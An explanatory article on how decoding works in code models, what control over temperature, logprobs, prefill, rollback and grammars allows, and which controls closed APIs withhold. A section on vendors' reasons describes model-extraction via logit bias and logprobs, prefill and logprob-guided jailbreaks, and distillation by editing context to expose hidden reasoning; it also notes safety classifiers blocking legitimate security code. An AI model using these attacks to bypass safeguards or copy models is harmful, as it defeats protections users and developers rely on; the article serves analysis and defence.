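# Testing open-weight code models with direct control of decoding, and what closed APIs withhold

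## How a model writes code token by token, and what controlling it means

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It writes them as it would any other text, one token at a time. A token is often part of a word or a symbol, and a short Python function takes a few dozen. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, a small program around the model uses those scores to pick one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. This procedure is called *decoding*. Whoever runs the model can intervene between any two tokens to stop the process, delete the last few lines and resume from an earlier point, or change the scores before the program picks the next token.

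Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open-weight model, because its trained parameters can be downloaded. Many commercial models are available only through a closed API, an interface to a model that only its developer or a licensed cloud can run, and the developer decides how much access customers get to the model's workings. People who evaluate such models may therefore ask what they could learn about generated code, or make more reliable in it, by controlling decoding directly that they could not by sending a prompt and reading the answer. The answer depends largely on the details of the decoding loop, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

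### The decoding loop

The text so far is the *prefix*. At the start it holds only the prompt; later it also holds whatever the model has written. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the model has got this far:

```python
def largest(nums):
    """Return the largest number in a non-empty list."""
    best =
```

From this prefix the model computes one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$, $V$ for the vocabulary and $T$ for a setting called temperature, the probability of $v$ is

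$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u/T}}$$

A real vocabulary runs to many thousands of tokens. In the invented numbers here only four have a score worth counting.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | at T = 0.5 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0` | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| `nums` | 2.6 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| `None` | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| `float` | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

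The top candidate, `0`, is a common beginner's mistake. A function that starts its search from 0 works on any list with a positive number but wrongly returns 0 for a list such as [-3, -1]. The token `nums` would probably lead to `nums[0]`, the first element of the list, which is a correct starting value. The token `float` would probably lead to `float("-inf")`, which is also correct. Whether `None` works depends on how the loop treats it.

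Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the candidate tokens, and raising it narrows them. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, explains that, at the limits, a temperature near zero always yields the top token and a very high one makes all tokens equally likely.

A decoding method then uses these probabilities to choose the next token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a stick divided into pieces, where each piece is as long as its token's probability. *Greedy decoding* always takes the longest piece, here `0`. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from them; with k = 2, `0` gets 0.60 and `nums` 0.40. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, typically between 0.9 and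 0.95. At 0.9 it would keep three of the four candidates here, since the top two add up to only 0.85.

*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that a fixed k discards plausible tokens where the distribution is flat and lets in implausible ones where it is sharp. Sharp distributions are common in code. After `for n`, the token `in` might have a probability of 0.99. Top-k with k = 50 would still leave 49 very unlikely tokens in the draw, while top-p at 0.9 would leave only `in`.

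The loop then appends the chosen token to the prefix and runs again until a *stop rule* ends it. In the experiments in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026), generation stopped when the model produced an end-of-sequence token, or after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, whichever came first.

With the same parameters and prompt, the model in the example writes the bug about half the time at temperature 1, two times in three at temperature 0.5, and always under greedy decoding. An error rate therefore describes a model together with a decoding method, and it is hard to interpret if the method is not reported.

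### Measuring how likely a text was

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Take the line `best = 0` with its line break, and let the four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.98, 0.51 and 0.97. The product is 0.29. Over hundreds of tokens such products become absurdly small, so people add logarithms instead. The logarithm of a token's probability is its *log probability*, or logprob, and the *average negative log-likelihood* of a text is

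$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, it is 0.31 for the example line. It would be zero if every token had probability one, and it grows as the text becomes less likely under the model.

This measure looks only at the tokens that ended up in the text. *Entropy* looks at all the candidates for one position, and measures how evenly the model spread its probability over them:

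$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v) \log p(v)$$

After `best =`, the entropy is 1.09, not far from the 1.39 that four equally likely tokens would give. After `for n`, it is 0.06, because `in` has probability 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01. Computing entropy exactly requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, including tokens the model never wrote, so even this measure needs an interface that returns more than the logprobs of the finished text.

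### Why code suits this kind of work

If the loop picks `0`, the model may well write everything else correctly:

```python
def largest(nums):
    """Return the largest number in a non-empty list."""
    best = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

One token out of a few dozen is wrong, and so is the function. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty in generated programs, uses the term *token fragility* for this property. A reader can usually recover the sense of an essay with a wrong word in it; a Python interpreter makes no such allowance. Ordinary left-to-right generation aggravates the trouble, because the loop only ever adds to the prefix. A human programmer who notices the slip goes back and edits the line. The model, as Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *ROCODE*, observe, can only carry on from its own mistake,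 which becomes part of the input to every later step. (Nothing forbids it to write a second line that overrides the first, but this is not how most programs look, and so not what a model trained on programs tends to produce.)

In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the token choices that made programs fail. They ran DeepSeek-Coder, an open-weight model with 6.7 billion parameters, with greedy decoding on the 164 short Python tasks of the HumanEval benchmark and compared the structure of the failed programs with reference solutions. A human annotator then confirmed the first token at which the logic went wrong. This gave 46 "drift points", 40 of them at the start of a line, where a choice between `for` and `return` can settle what the whole function does. The median entropy was 1.26 at the drift points and 0.03 everywhere else. At the drift points, the correct token was often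 the model's second or third choice.

That last finding is the main reason to expect control of decoding to help, because if the right token is already near the top of the list, picking a different token may be enough, without retraining the model. But the study covers one fairly small model and only errors that show up as a structural difference from a reference solution, so it might miss a wrong constant. The pattern of a few uncertain tokens among many near-certain ones also appears in code for designing hardware, where *EARL* (2025) reports that over 80% of tokens have an entropy below 0.15, while the few high values fall on tokens that govern control and timing.

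High entropy does not reliably mark bugs. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares correct and incorrect programs by the least confident tenth of their tokens, and the two groups overlap heavily. Many wrong programs contain no spot where the model was visibly unsure. In the example, the entropy would have been just as high if the model had sampled `nums`. Entropy shows where the model had more than one plausible option, but a separate check is needed to judge which option was right.

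Code can be checked automatically. A parser checks whether the text is valid Python, a compiler or type checker looks for further kinds of error, and tests run the program and compare its output with the expected one. The faulty `largest` passes any parser or type checker, and only a test with an all-negative list exposes it. A program that passes its tests has *functional correctness*, which is a stronger property than compiling, though only as strong as the tests. These checks take little compute, so an evaluator can apply them to thousands of programs. With a little patching, they even work on unfinished programs. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) complete the open indentation blocks of a partial program and put a temporary `break` into any open `while` loop, so that they can execute the code after each new line.

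### Stopping, going back, changing the scores

The simplest control is the stop rule. After `return best` the function is complete, but the model may continue with a second function or a few lines that print examples. The evaluator can wait for the end token, stop at a chosen string such as a new `def` at the start of a line, or set a length limit. If a length limit cuts the output just before `return best`, the remaining code is valid Python that always returns `None`, and the tests will count the evaluator's error as the model's. A stop rule needs only a check that runs after each token. *Utilities for Generation*, from Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used library for running open-weight models, describes a `StoppingCriteria` class that allows conditions on length, elapsed time or particular strings, as well as custom rules that use the scores. The evaluator can also pause generation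 at every line break, run the parser, and then continue.

*Rollback* starts from such a pause. If a test with [-3, -1] fails, the evaluator deletes everything after `best =` and resumes the loop from there, keeping the sound part of the prefix. Under greedy decoding, the same prefix gives the same logits, so the model would pick `0` again. Rollback therefore also needs some randomness or a penalty on the failed branch. Wu and colleagues multiply the weight of a branch by 0.9 each time it fails. With the numbers in the table, the `0` branch would have to fail four times before `nums` overtook it.

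To roll back, the software must accept an edited prefix. The simplest form of this is *prefill*, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. Anyone who can prefill can roll back by resending the shortened text, but the model must then process the whole prefix again. Users who run the model on their own machines can reduce this computation by reusing the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the model's attention layers (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) during generation. Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* shows how to fill a cache once with a prefix and copy it for several different continuations, and the library can also crop a cache to an earlier length.

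Rollback is harder in models that combine attention with recurrent layers, as many recent ones do. Recurrent layers compress the entire history into a state of fixed size and discard the inputs. Qwen3.5 has three such layers for each attention layer. An attention cache rolls back by moving a pointer, but a recurrent state, in the words of the technical post *ReplaySSM*, "has no undo". Serving software therefore saves copies of the state. In SGLang, a program for running models at scale, a recurrent state can be reused only at the exact position of a saved checkpoint, according to LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), which gives Kimi-K3 as an example. Rolling back to any other position requires recomputing from an earlier checkpoint. *ReplaySSM* proposes keeping the most recent inputs in a small buffer, so that short rollbacks again take little work. Rollback is still possible in all these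 models, but the extra work adds up in an experiment with thousands of rollbacks.

A *logit-level intervention* changes the scores before the loop picks a token. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest form, adding a constant to the logits of selected tokens, to control reading level, politeness and toxicity in prose rather than code. In the example, adding 1 to the logit of `nums` raises its probability from 0.34 to 0.59. Setting the logit of `0` to minus infinity excludes that token and leaves `nums` with 0.70. Logit-level interventions act directly on the choice of token, whereas a prompt changes only the model's input, training changes its parameters, and activation steering changes its internal states.

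*Constrained decoding* is the special case in which a program, the *constrainer*, blocks every next token that would break a given rule, such as the grammar of Python. Enforcing that grammar would not have helped here, because all four candidates are grammatical. The bias towards `nums` worked only because whoever added it already knew the answer. To be useful on unseen tasks, an intervention needs another source of knowledge, such as a grammar, a type checker, a failed test or statistics from other programs.

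The software must let the evaluator read and change the logits. Hugging Face's library can return both the unprocessed logits and the scores after all adjustments. An evaluator who wants to know the probability the model gave a token before any adjustments has to record the unprocessed logits.

### Three ways to reach a model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can use all of these controls, though this takes hardware and some engineering. The same model may also be available from a *host*, a company that runs open-weight models for others and sells access. The parameters are still public, but the host runs the decoding software, so its customers may not have all of the controls. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the instructions for adding one's own logit-level code to a popular serving program, the server loads such code when it starts, and nobody can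 add more for a single request. A customer can therefore only switch on and configure what the host has installed. With a closed API, the customer has neither the parameters nor the server, and can use only the controls that the vendor exposes.

Even with the most limited API, a user can generate a program, run the tests, and start again if it fails. This is a strong method, and direct control is an improvement only if it does better with the same compute. Wu and colleagues compared rollback with restarts under an equal token budget, and rollback solved more tasks. Biagiola and colleagues compared type-constrained decoding with ordinary decoding for TypeScript in six models, and the constrained programs passed their tests less often in nearly every setting.

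## Checking what closed APIs withhold, and why

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave customers less control over decoding on their newest models. In January, a developer could still set the temperature on Anthropic's best model and write the first words of its answer, but both requests now fail on the company's best models. The table compares the three vendors' recent models in autumn 2026 with an open-weight model running on the evaluator's own machine.

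| Control | OpenAI, GPT-6 family | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash and later | Self-run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Only with reasoning off, on GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Default values only | Ignored; errors announced for later generations | Any value |
| Logit bias | No entry in the GPT-6 guide | No such parameter | No such parameter | Any change to any score |
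| Logprobs | Only with reasoning off, on GPT-6 Sol and Luna | No such parameter | Not returned | Whole vocabulary |
| Stop strings | No entry in the GPT-6 guide | Yes; no change announced | Yes; no change announced | Any rule |
| Prefill | No | Error | Error | Yes |
| Custom grammars | Lark or regex, in custom tools | JSON schemas only | JSON schemas only | Any |
| Visible reasoning | Summary at most | Summary at most | Summary at most | Full text |
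| Stopping and resuming mid-answer | New instructions, but no editing | Stopping only | Stopping only | At any token |

The rows on logit bias and stop strings are the least certain. Migration guides mostly list changes, so a parameter they leave out may work, fail or do nothing. Anyone who depends on such a parameter should send a test request first.

### Temperature, top-p and logprobs

At OpenAI, access to these settings depends on whether the model reasons. OpenAI's current models reason in private text before they answer, and the *reasoning effort* setting controls how much of that text they write. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from every request unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", as did GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, and GPT-6.1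 Sol do not, so no customer can get token probabilities from either. An evaluator can get logprobs from Luna, but they are poor evidence about Astra because they come from a less capable model answering without reasoning.

Anthropic removed the sampling settings in steps. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, and its successor Opus 4.8 return a 400 error (invalid request) for any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the permitted values for a later model: temperature must be 1.0 or absent, top-p must be 0.99 or absent, and a request may not contain both. On August 20, version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python client dropped all three parameters from its methods. At least one older model still accepts them, since a November entry in the release notes describes what happens when a request to Claude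 Sonnet 4.6 sets a temperature other than the default. The Claude API has never offered logprobs.

Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, with the release of Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google, 2026). According to Google's guide to these models, the API ignores the three parameters for now, but later generations will return a 400 error. Gemini 3.7 Flash still ignores them, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, but returns an error for `candidate_count`, which used to produce several answers from one request. An evaluator who wants twenty programs for one task must now send the prompt twenty times. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on October 13 (Google, 2026). It is a new generation, so it should return the announced error, and a single request would show whether it does.

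Google dropped logprobs from its newer Gemini models with less notice. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs but that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not, through either of Google's two APIs, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The answer, which gave no reason, was that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was "WAI" ("working as intended").

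### Errors and silently ignored settings

An evaluator is better off if the API returns an error than if it ignores a setting, because an experiment with an ignored setting still runs to the end and produces plausible numbers. Schmalbach, a software developer, points out in a post about Google's change that a request can stay valid while the developer loses a control the application relied on.

An intermediary can also hide an error that the vendor's API would return. Anthropic's API rejects a non-default temperature on Opus 4.7. OpenRouter (2026), a gateway that passes requests on to many vendors, says it ignores the parameter for that model. Someone who uses the gateway to compare Opus 4.7 at temperatures 0 and 0.7 is therefore testing the same setting twice, and may wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't affect the code.

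A small experiment can detect whether an API ignores the temperature setting. In the `largest` function from the previous section, the model starts its search from `0` with probability 0.67 at temperature 0.5 and 0.39 at temperature 2. If the API applies the setting, an evaluator who generates 100 programs at each temperature should find `best = 0` in about 67 and 39 of them. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 28-point difference would be easy to detect. If the API ignores the setting, the two counts will differ only by chance. The test needs a task on which the model's programs vary, because on an easy task nearly all of them will be the same at any temperature.

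Many developers used temperature to make output repeatable. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* asks how to replace `temperature=0`, which gave "deterministic-ish" output, and complains that Anthropic made the switch on the day of release, with no deprecation period. Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules for the use case. That can concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but the server still samples at random. If an instruction raises the correct token's probability from 0.51 to 0.90, one program in ten still comes out differently.

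### Prefill, edited history and hidden reasoning

Anthropic was the main vendor to offer prefill, which lets a developer write the start of the model's answer, but ended it with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a 400 error for any request that uses prefill, and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt. Since Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's API has returned the same error whenever the last non-empty message in a request is from the model. OpenAI's chat models never offered prefill.

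Without prefill, an evaluator cannot roll back to the middle of an answer. The nearest substitute is to paste the unfinished program into a new message and ask the model to continue it. But the model treats that code as material from the user. It may repeat the opening lines, change them, or add an explanation, and the evaluator must join the two pieces by hand. A method that depends on resuming right after `best =` no longer has an exact equivalent.

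Forcing a model to use a tool was a weaker way to control the start of its answer. A *tool* here is a function that the developer describes to the model, and that the model can call by writing its name and arguments. Requiring a call ruled out a reply in ordinary prose. Since Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, a request that forces a call returns an error. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction for that model and recommends saying in the prompt when the tool applies. OpenAI's API still lets developers require a particular function.

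Anthropic also restricts what customers may change in earlier parts of a conversation. Its models return their reasoning as encrypted *thinking blocks*, which the customer sends back with each new message so that the model can use them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before a block are the same as when the model produced it. If they differ, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, the check applies to API accounts created from August 31, 2026. On Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, it applies to everyone.

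The rule still allows some experiments with agents. Suppose a model writes `largest`, runs a test that fails, and tries a repair. An evaluator can delete the failed test and everything after it, then continue from there with a different message, because the remaining reasoning blocks still have their original history. But the evaluator cannot change the first message, keep the later reasoning, and see whether the repair comes out differently, which would be a natural way to find out which part of the context caused an error. If the evaluator removes the reasoning blocks, the API accepts the request, but the model no longer has the reasoning whose effect the evaluator wanted to measure.

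Sharing transcripts has also become harder. On Fable 5.2 and several other recent models, a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If another laboratory replays a published transcript from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, so the results may differ even if the visible text is identical.

Customers never see the reasoning itself. Anthropic returns a summary on request and nothing readable by default. Requests that press Opus 5.5 to reproduce its reasoning in the answer may be refused under the category `reasoning_extraction`. On a self-run model, the reasoning is ordinary tokens, so the evaluator can read the sentence containing the decision to start from 0, delete it and resume generation.

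OpenAI offers one feature, *mid-turn steering*, that comes close to intervening in mid-answer. A developer can send GPT-6 a correction while it works, and the API keeps the completed work and adds the correction. This may well be enough for an agent that is editing the wrong file. However, the feature can only add to the prefix, not delete from it, so a bad line stays in the model's context, followed by the correction.

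### Grammars and schemas

Constrained decoding is the only kind of logit-level control that all three vendors still offer, though to different degrees. Anthropic and Google accept a JSON schema, which specifies the fields a structured answer must contain and the type of each. This does little for code, because a schema can require a field named `program` that holds a string, but any text is a valid string, including Python with a missing bracket. Anthropic also withholds the feature on Fable 5.2 from organizations that manage their own encryption keys.

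OpenAI goes further. Its guide to function calling describes *custom tools*, which take free text from the model instead of JSON. The developer can attach a grammar to this text, written either as a regular expression or in the notation of Lark, a Python parsing library. LLGuidance, an open-source library, then restricts the model's output to text that fits the grammar. The API may return an error if the grammar is too complex.

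OpenAI's version of Lark suits small languages better than Python. It excludes, among other things, the `%declare` directive, lookarounds (patterns that check the neighbouring text without consuming it) and token priorities. The Python grammar that comes with Lark can't be used unchanged, because it needs `%declare` for indentation, where a program outside the grammar works out where each block begins and ends, and lookarounds to find the end of a string. A query language for one database, or a configuration format with a dozen commands, is a more realistic target.

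It is unclear whether constrained output always conforms to the grammar. OpenAI states that the grammar limits sampling, yet its troubleshooting advice covers tools that receive unexpected tokens. It attributes these to a mismatch between the grammar developers intended and the one they wrote. The lexer, which cuts text into units before the grammar rules apply, always takes the longest match, so two overlapping definitions can admit text that the developer meant to exclude. OpenAI also warns of output that is valid but wrong in meaning, and often very long or repetitive. An evaluator should therefore run a separate parser over every result and count parse failures separately from failed tests.

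A grammar can in principle replace part of what prefill used to do. This regular expression requires the function to start with two given lines and leaves the rest open:

```
^def largest\(nums\):\n    best = nums\[0\]\n[\s\S]{0,2000}$
```

The constrainer would allow only the tokens that spell out those lines, and the model would then continue from them. OpenAI does not describe this use. A reasoning model plans its program before the constrained text begins, so the required lines may clash with a plan built around `best = 0`. An ordinary prefill avoids this problem when the model does not reason first.

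### The reasons for withholding control

The vendors say very little about why they impose these restrictions. OpenAI and Google tell developers to remove the sampling parameters in their guides to GPT-6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but don't say why. Anthropic has published a detailed reason for one restriction, the check on thinking blocks. The likely reasons for the other restrictions come from security research and from how the models work.

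The best-documented risk is that probabilities reveal part of the model itself. Carlini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. In the last step of a language model, a matrix $W$ turns an internal vector $g(x)$ of length $h$ into one logit for each token in the vocabulary $V$:

$$z = W\,g(x), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{|V| \times h}$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but $h$ is only a few thousand, and every list of logits lies in a space of $h$ dimensions. An attacker sends more than $h$ different prompts, stacks the lists of logits into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent directions it contains. The rank equals $h$, the width of the model. A standard factorization of the same matrix gives $W$, up to an unknown linear transformation.

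No API returned a full list of logits, but OpenAI's returned the logprobs of the top few tokens and also accepted a logit bias. The attacker could add a large bias $B$ to any token $i$ to lift it into the top few, next to a reference token $r$. In the difference between their logprobs, the normalizing sum of the softmax cancels:

$$\log p(i) - \log p(r) = (z_i + B) - z_r$$

Since $B$ is known, this gives the logit of $i$ relative to $r$. Repeating the step for every token produces the whole list. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

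The attack explains why a vendor would not offer logit bias and detailed logprobs together, but it does not justify everything that has disappeared since. It recovered only one layer out of dozens, and it does not need prefill or a choice of temperature. Carlini and colleagues discuss, among other defences, letting a request use logit bias or logprobs but not both, which would leave each available for other work.

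Distillation is a more pressing worry for the vendors. In distillation, a developer trains a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Logprobs make this more efficient. After `best =`, for example, the sampled token gives the student only the teacher's choice, `0`, while logprobs also give the probabilities of alternatives such as `nums` (0.34) and `None` (0.08), which would otherwise take many samples to estimate. Reasoning is similarly valuable because it shows how the teacher reached the answer.

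Anthropic says it protects thinking blocks to prevent distillation. It explains that a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic describes this as a common technique in campaigns that run thousands of fake accounts, and adds that models trained on this reasoning may gain capabilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. In September 2026, about a week after the check first took effect, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The accusation shows that concern about distillation goes beyond the vendors, but it does not show how much of the copying relied on edited histories, and Anthropic gives no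 figures.

Prefill has a different weakness. A model that refuses a harmful request usually does so in its first few words, so if the user prefills those words with agreement, the model often goes on to comply. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion bypassed the safeguards of every Claude model of the time, using either prefill or prompts developed on other models. Against models that exposed logprobs, they repeatedly changed a string at the end of the prompt and kept the changes that raised the probability of an agreeable first word. Both controls helped attackers, which is a serious argument against giving them to anonymous customers of a very capable model.

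Some controls also fit poorly with models that reason before they answer. If a customer writes the start of the answer, the vendor has to decide whether the model should reason before that text, after it or not at all. The vendors use effort as the main setting for these models, and Anthropic describes it as the control for depth of thinking, speed and cost. One setting with five levels is easier to test and support than every combination of temperature, top-p and top-k.

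Watermarking may be another reason. Anthropic puts a statistical mark in the text of its recent models. It warns in its release notes that requests to Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k might produce text without the mark. This suggests that the mark depends on how the server samples tokens. If so, fixing the sampling settings would protect it. Anthropic has not said that it removed the settings for this reason.

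### What the limits cost

Critics can fairly call these limits policy choices, because the software evidently supports the features that customers aren't allowed to use. OpenAI returns logprobs from GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs when its successors did not.

The vendors also interrupt generation themselves. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 writes, and sometimes pauses the output for several seconds while they review it. Anthropic runs safety classifiers while models such as Claude Fable 5 write, and if one blocks a response, the response ends with the stop reason `refusal`. Technically, this is much like an evaluator's loop that pauses at a line break, runs a check, and then continues or stops. But the vendor chooses the check, and the customer cannot add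 one for missing brackets or failed tests.

These interruptions can distort the scores in code evaluations. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may block legitimate work, particularly where defence and attack look alike at first, as they often do in tests of security code. If the evaluator scores a blocked answer as a failed program, the model will look worse at programming than it is. Anthropic's optional fallback sends refused requests to another model (Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 for Fable 5.2), so the final score describes a mixture of models. An evaluator should leave the fallback off and report refusals separately.

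It is harder to say how much reliability customers lose. The critics' strongest example is rollback, which solved more tasks than restarts in the equal-budget comparison by Wu and colleagues. Customers can no longer reproduce it exactly on these vendors' newest models, nor can they use entropy to see where those models' predictions were uncertain. But the experiments on rollback and entropy used open-weight models, many of them small. A reasoning model can draft `best = 0` in its hidden reasoning and correct it to handle negative numbers before the answer begins, so it may already get some of the benefit of rollback. Nobody outside the vendors can measure how much of that benefit GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 already gets, because the comparison would require the controls that the APIs withhold.

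Some of the lost controls were not worth having. In the experiments of Biagiola and colleagues, type constraints lowered the share of programs that passed their tests, so a customer who cannot apply them to Claude may have lost nothing. Users' complaints about temperature rest mostly on experience. In the forum thread *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one user argues that long conversations need lower values and that Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore unsuitable for them, but gives no measurements. Fixed settings also help a little in evaluating how a product behaves for its ordinary users, since two evaluators can no longer get different results by choosing different temperatures.

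The case for withholding access is strongest for prefill and raw reasoning, because known attacks use each of them directly. It is weaker for logprobs, because an API could return only the logprob of each chosen token. An evaluator could still compute a program's average negative log-likelihood, though not the entropy, and a distiller or an extractor would get much less than from a list of alternatives. Some risk would remain, since an attacker searching for a prompt that makes the model start with an agreeable word needs only that word's probability. The case is weakest for temperature, since none of the three vendors has published a safety reason for fixing it.

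Defenders of the limits can reply that a vendor cannot tell an evaluator from an attacker by looking at a request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that the same edits to earlier context can serve legitimate uses or distillation. The company first applied the check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and two months later extended it to every account on its newest model. The check makes distillation harder but does not prevent it, because distillers can still train on the visible answers. It also forces honest developers to rewrite any software that shortens or edits a conversation.

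Verified access would be one way to separate the two groups, and Anthropic already uses it for another purpose. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2 but is open only to organizations that have passed one of Anthropic's verification programs, such as the one for cybersecurity work. Both models have the same restrictions on decoding, so an approved security team still gets a 400 error when it tries to write the first line of the model's answer.

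## Setting up a test that can be repeated and compared fairly

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can hold every part of the set-up constant, which no customer of a closed API can do, but few parts stay constant by default. In tests, decoding methods often differ by only a few percentage points, and changing the serving software alone can move a score that far.

### Fixing the model, the prompt and the software

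The evaluator should first record the exact version of the weights, called the *revision*, because a name such as `Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B` points to an online repository whose owner can replace the files. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, is a good example. It lists revision c1899de for Qwen3-0.6B, fixes the seed that drew the test questions and keeps the logits on disk, so anyone with the files can recompute its figures without a GPU.

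Next are the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the *chat template*, which wraps the user's request in the markers that the model saw in training. Llama 3.2's template writes the date into the system prompt, so the prompts change if a test runs past midnight. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the changing date alone made up to 37.6% of prompts seem to give different answers on different GPUs, and they then used a fixed date.

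The *inference engine*, the program that runs the model, can also alter the prompt. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five engines, with Hugging Face's library as the reference. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same and set the temperature to 0. One engine, Ollama, put an extra start-of-text token before the prompt even in its raw mode. Removing that token raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.3 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Switching it off raised a small DeepSeek reasoning model's score by 11.7 points. Such a penalty looks like a poor idea for code, which has to repeat names. For example, `best` occurs four times in the six-line `largest` function.

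On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the best and worst engines differed by 2.6 to 5.7 points, depending on the model. No engine was best everywhere, so these gaps are little help in choosing one. They matter a great deal, however, if the methods being compared run on different engines. This can easily happen, since a researcher may write a rollback loop in Hugging Face's library and take the baseline from a faster engine such as vLLM. Readers often cannot check which engine a paper used. Among 2,257 papers that ran open-weight models locally and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the engine.

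A usable record includes the engine and its version, the number format of the weights, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and every decoding setting, preferably with a container that holds the whole environment. For each program, the evaluator should log the seed, the reason generation stopped and the raw token IDs. The token IDs are needed because a tokenizer can often split the same text in more than one way, so a replay from the text alone could start from a different prefix. The seed alone is not enough to reproduce a run because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it fixes the random draw but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

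### Why temperature 0 can give different outputs

The same prompt can produce two different programs even at temperature 0. The choice of token is no longer random, but the logits can change slightly between runs.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half of 0.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again.

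Each logit comes from a long chain of such sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel, using a small program called a *kernel*. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how the choice of kernel depends on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests the server processes together. When there are few requests, the kernel may divide one sum among several parts of the GPU to keep them all busy. It doesn't need to do this when there are many, so it adds the same numbers in a different order. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

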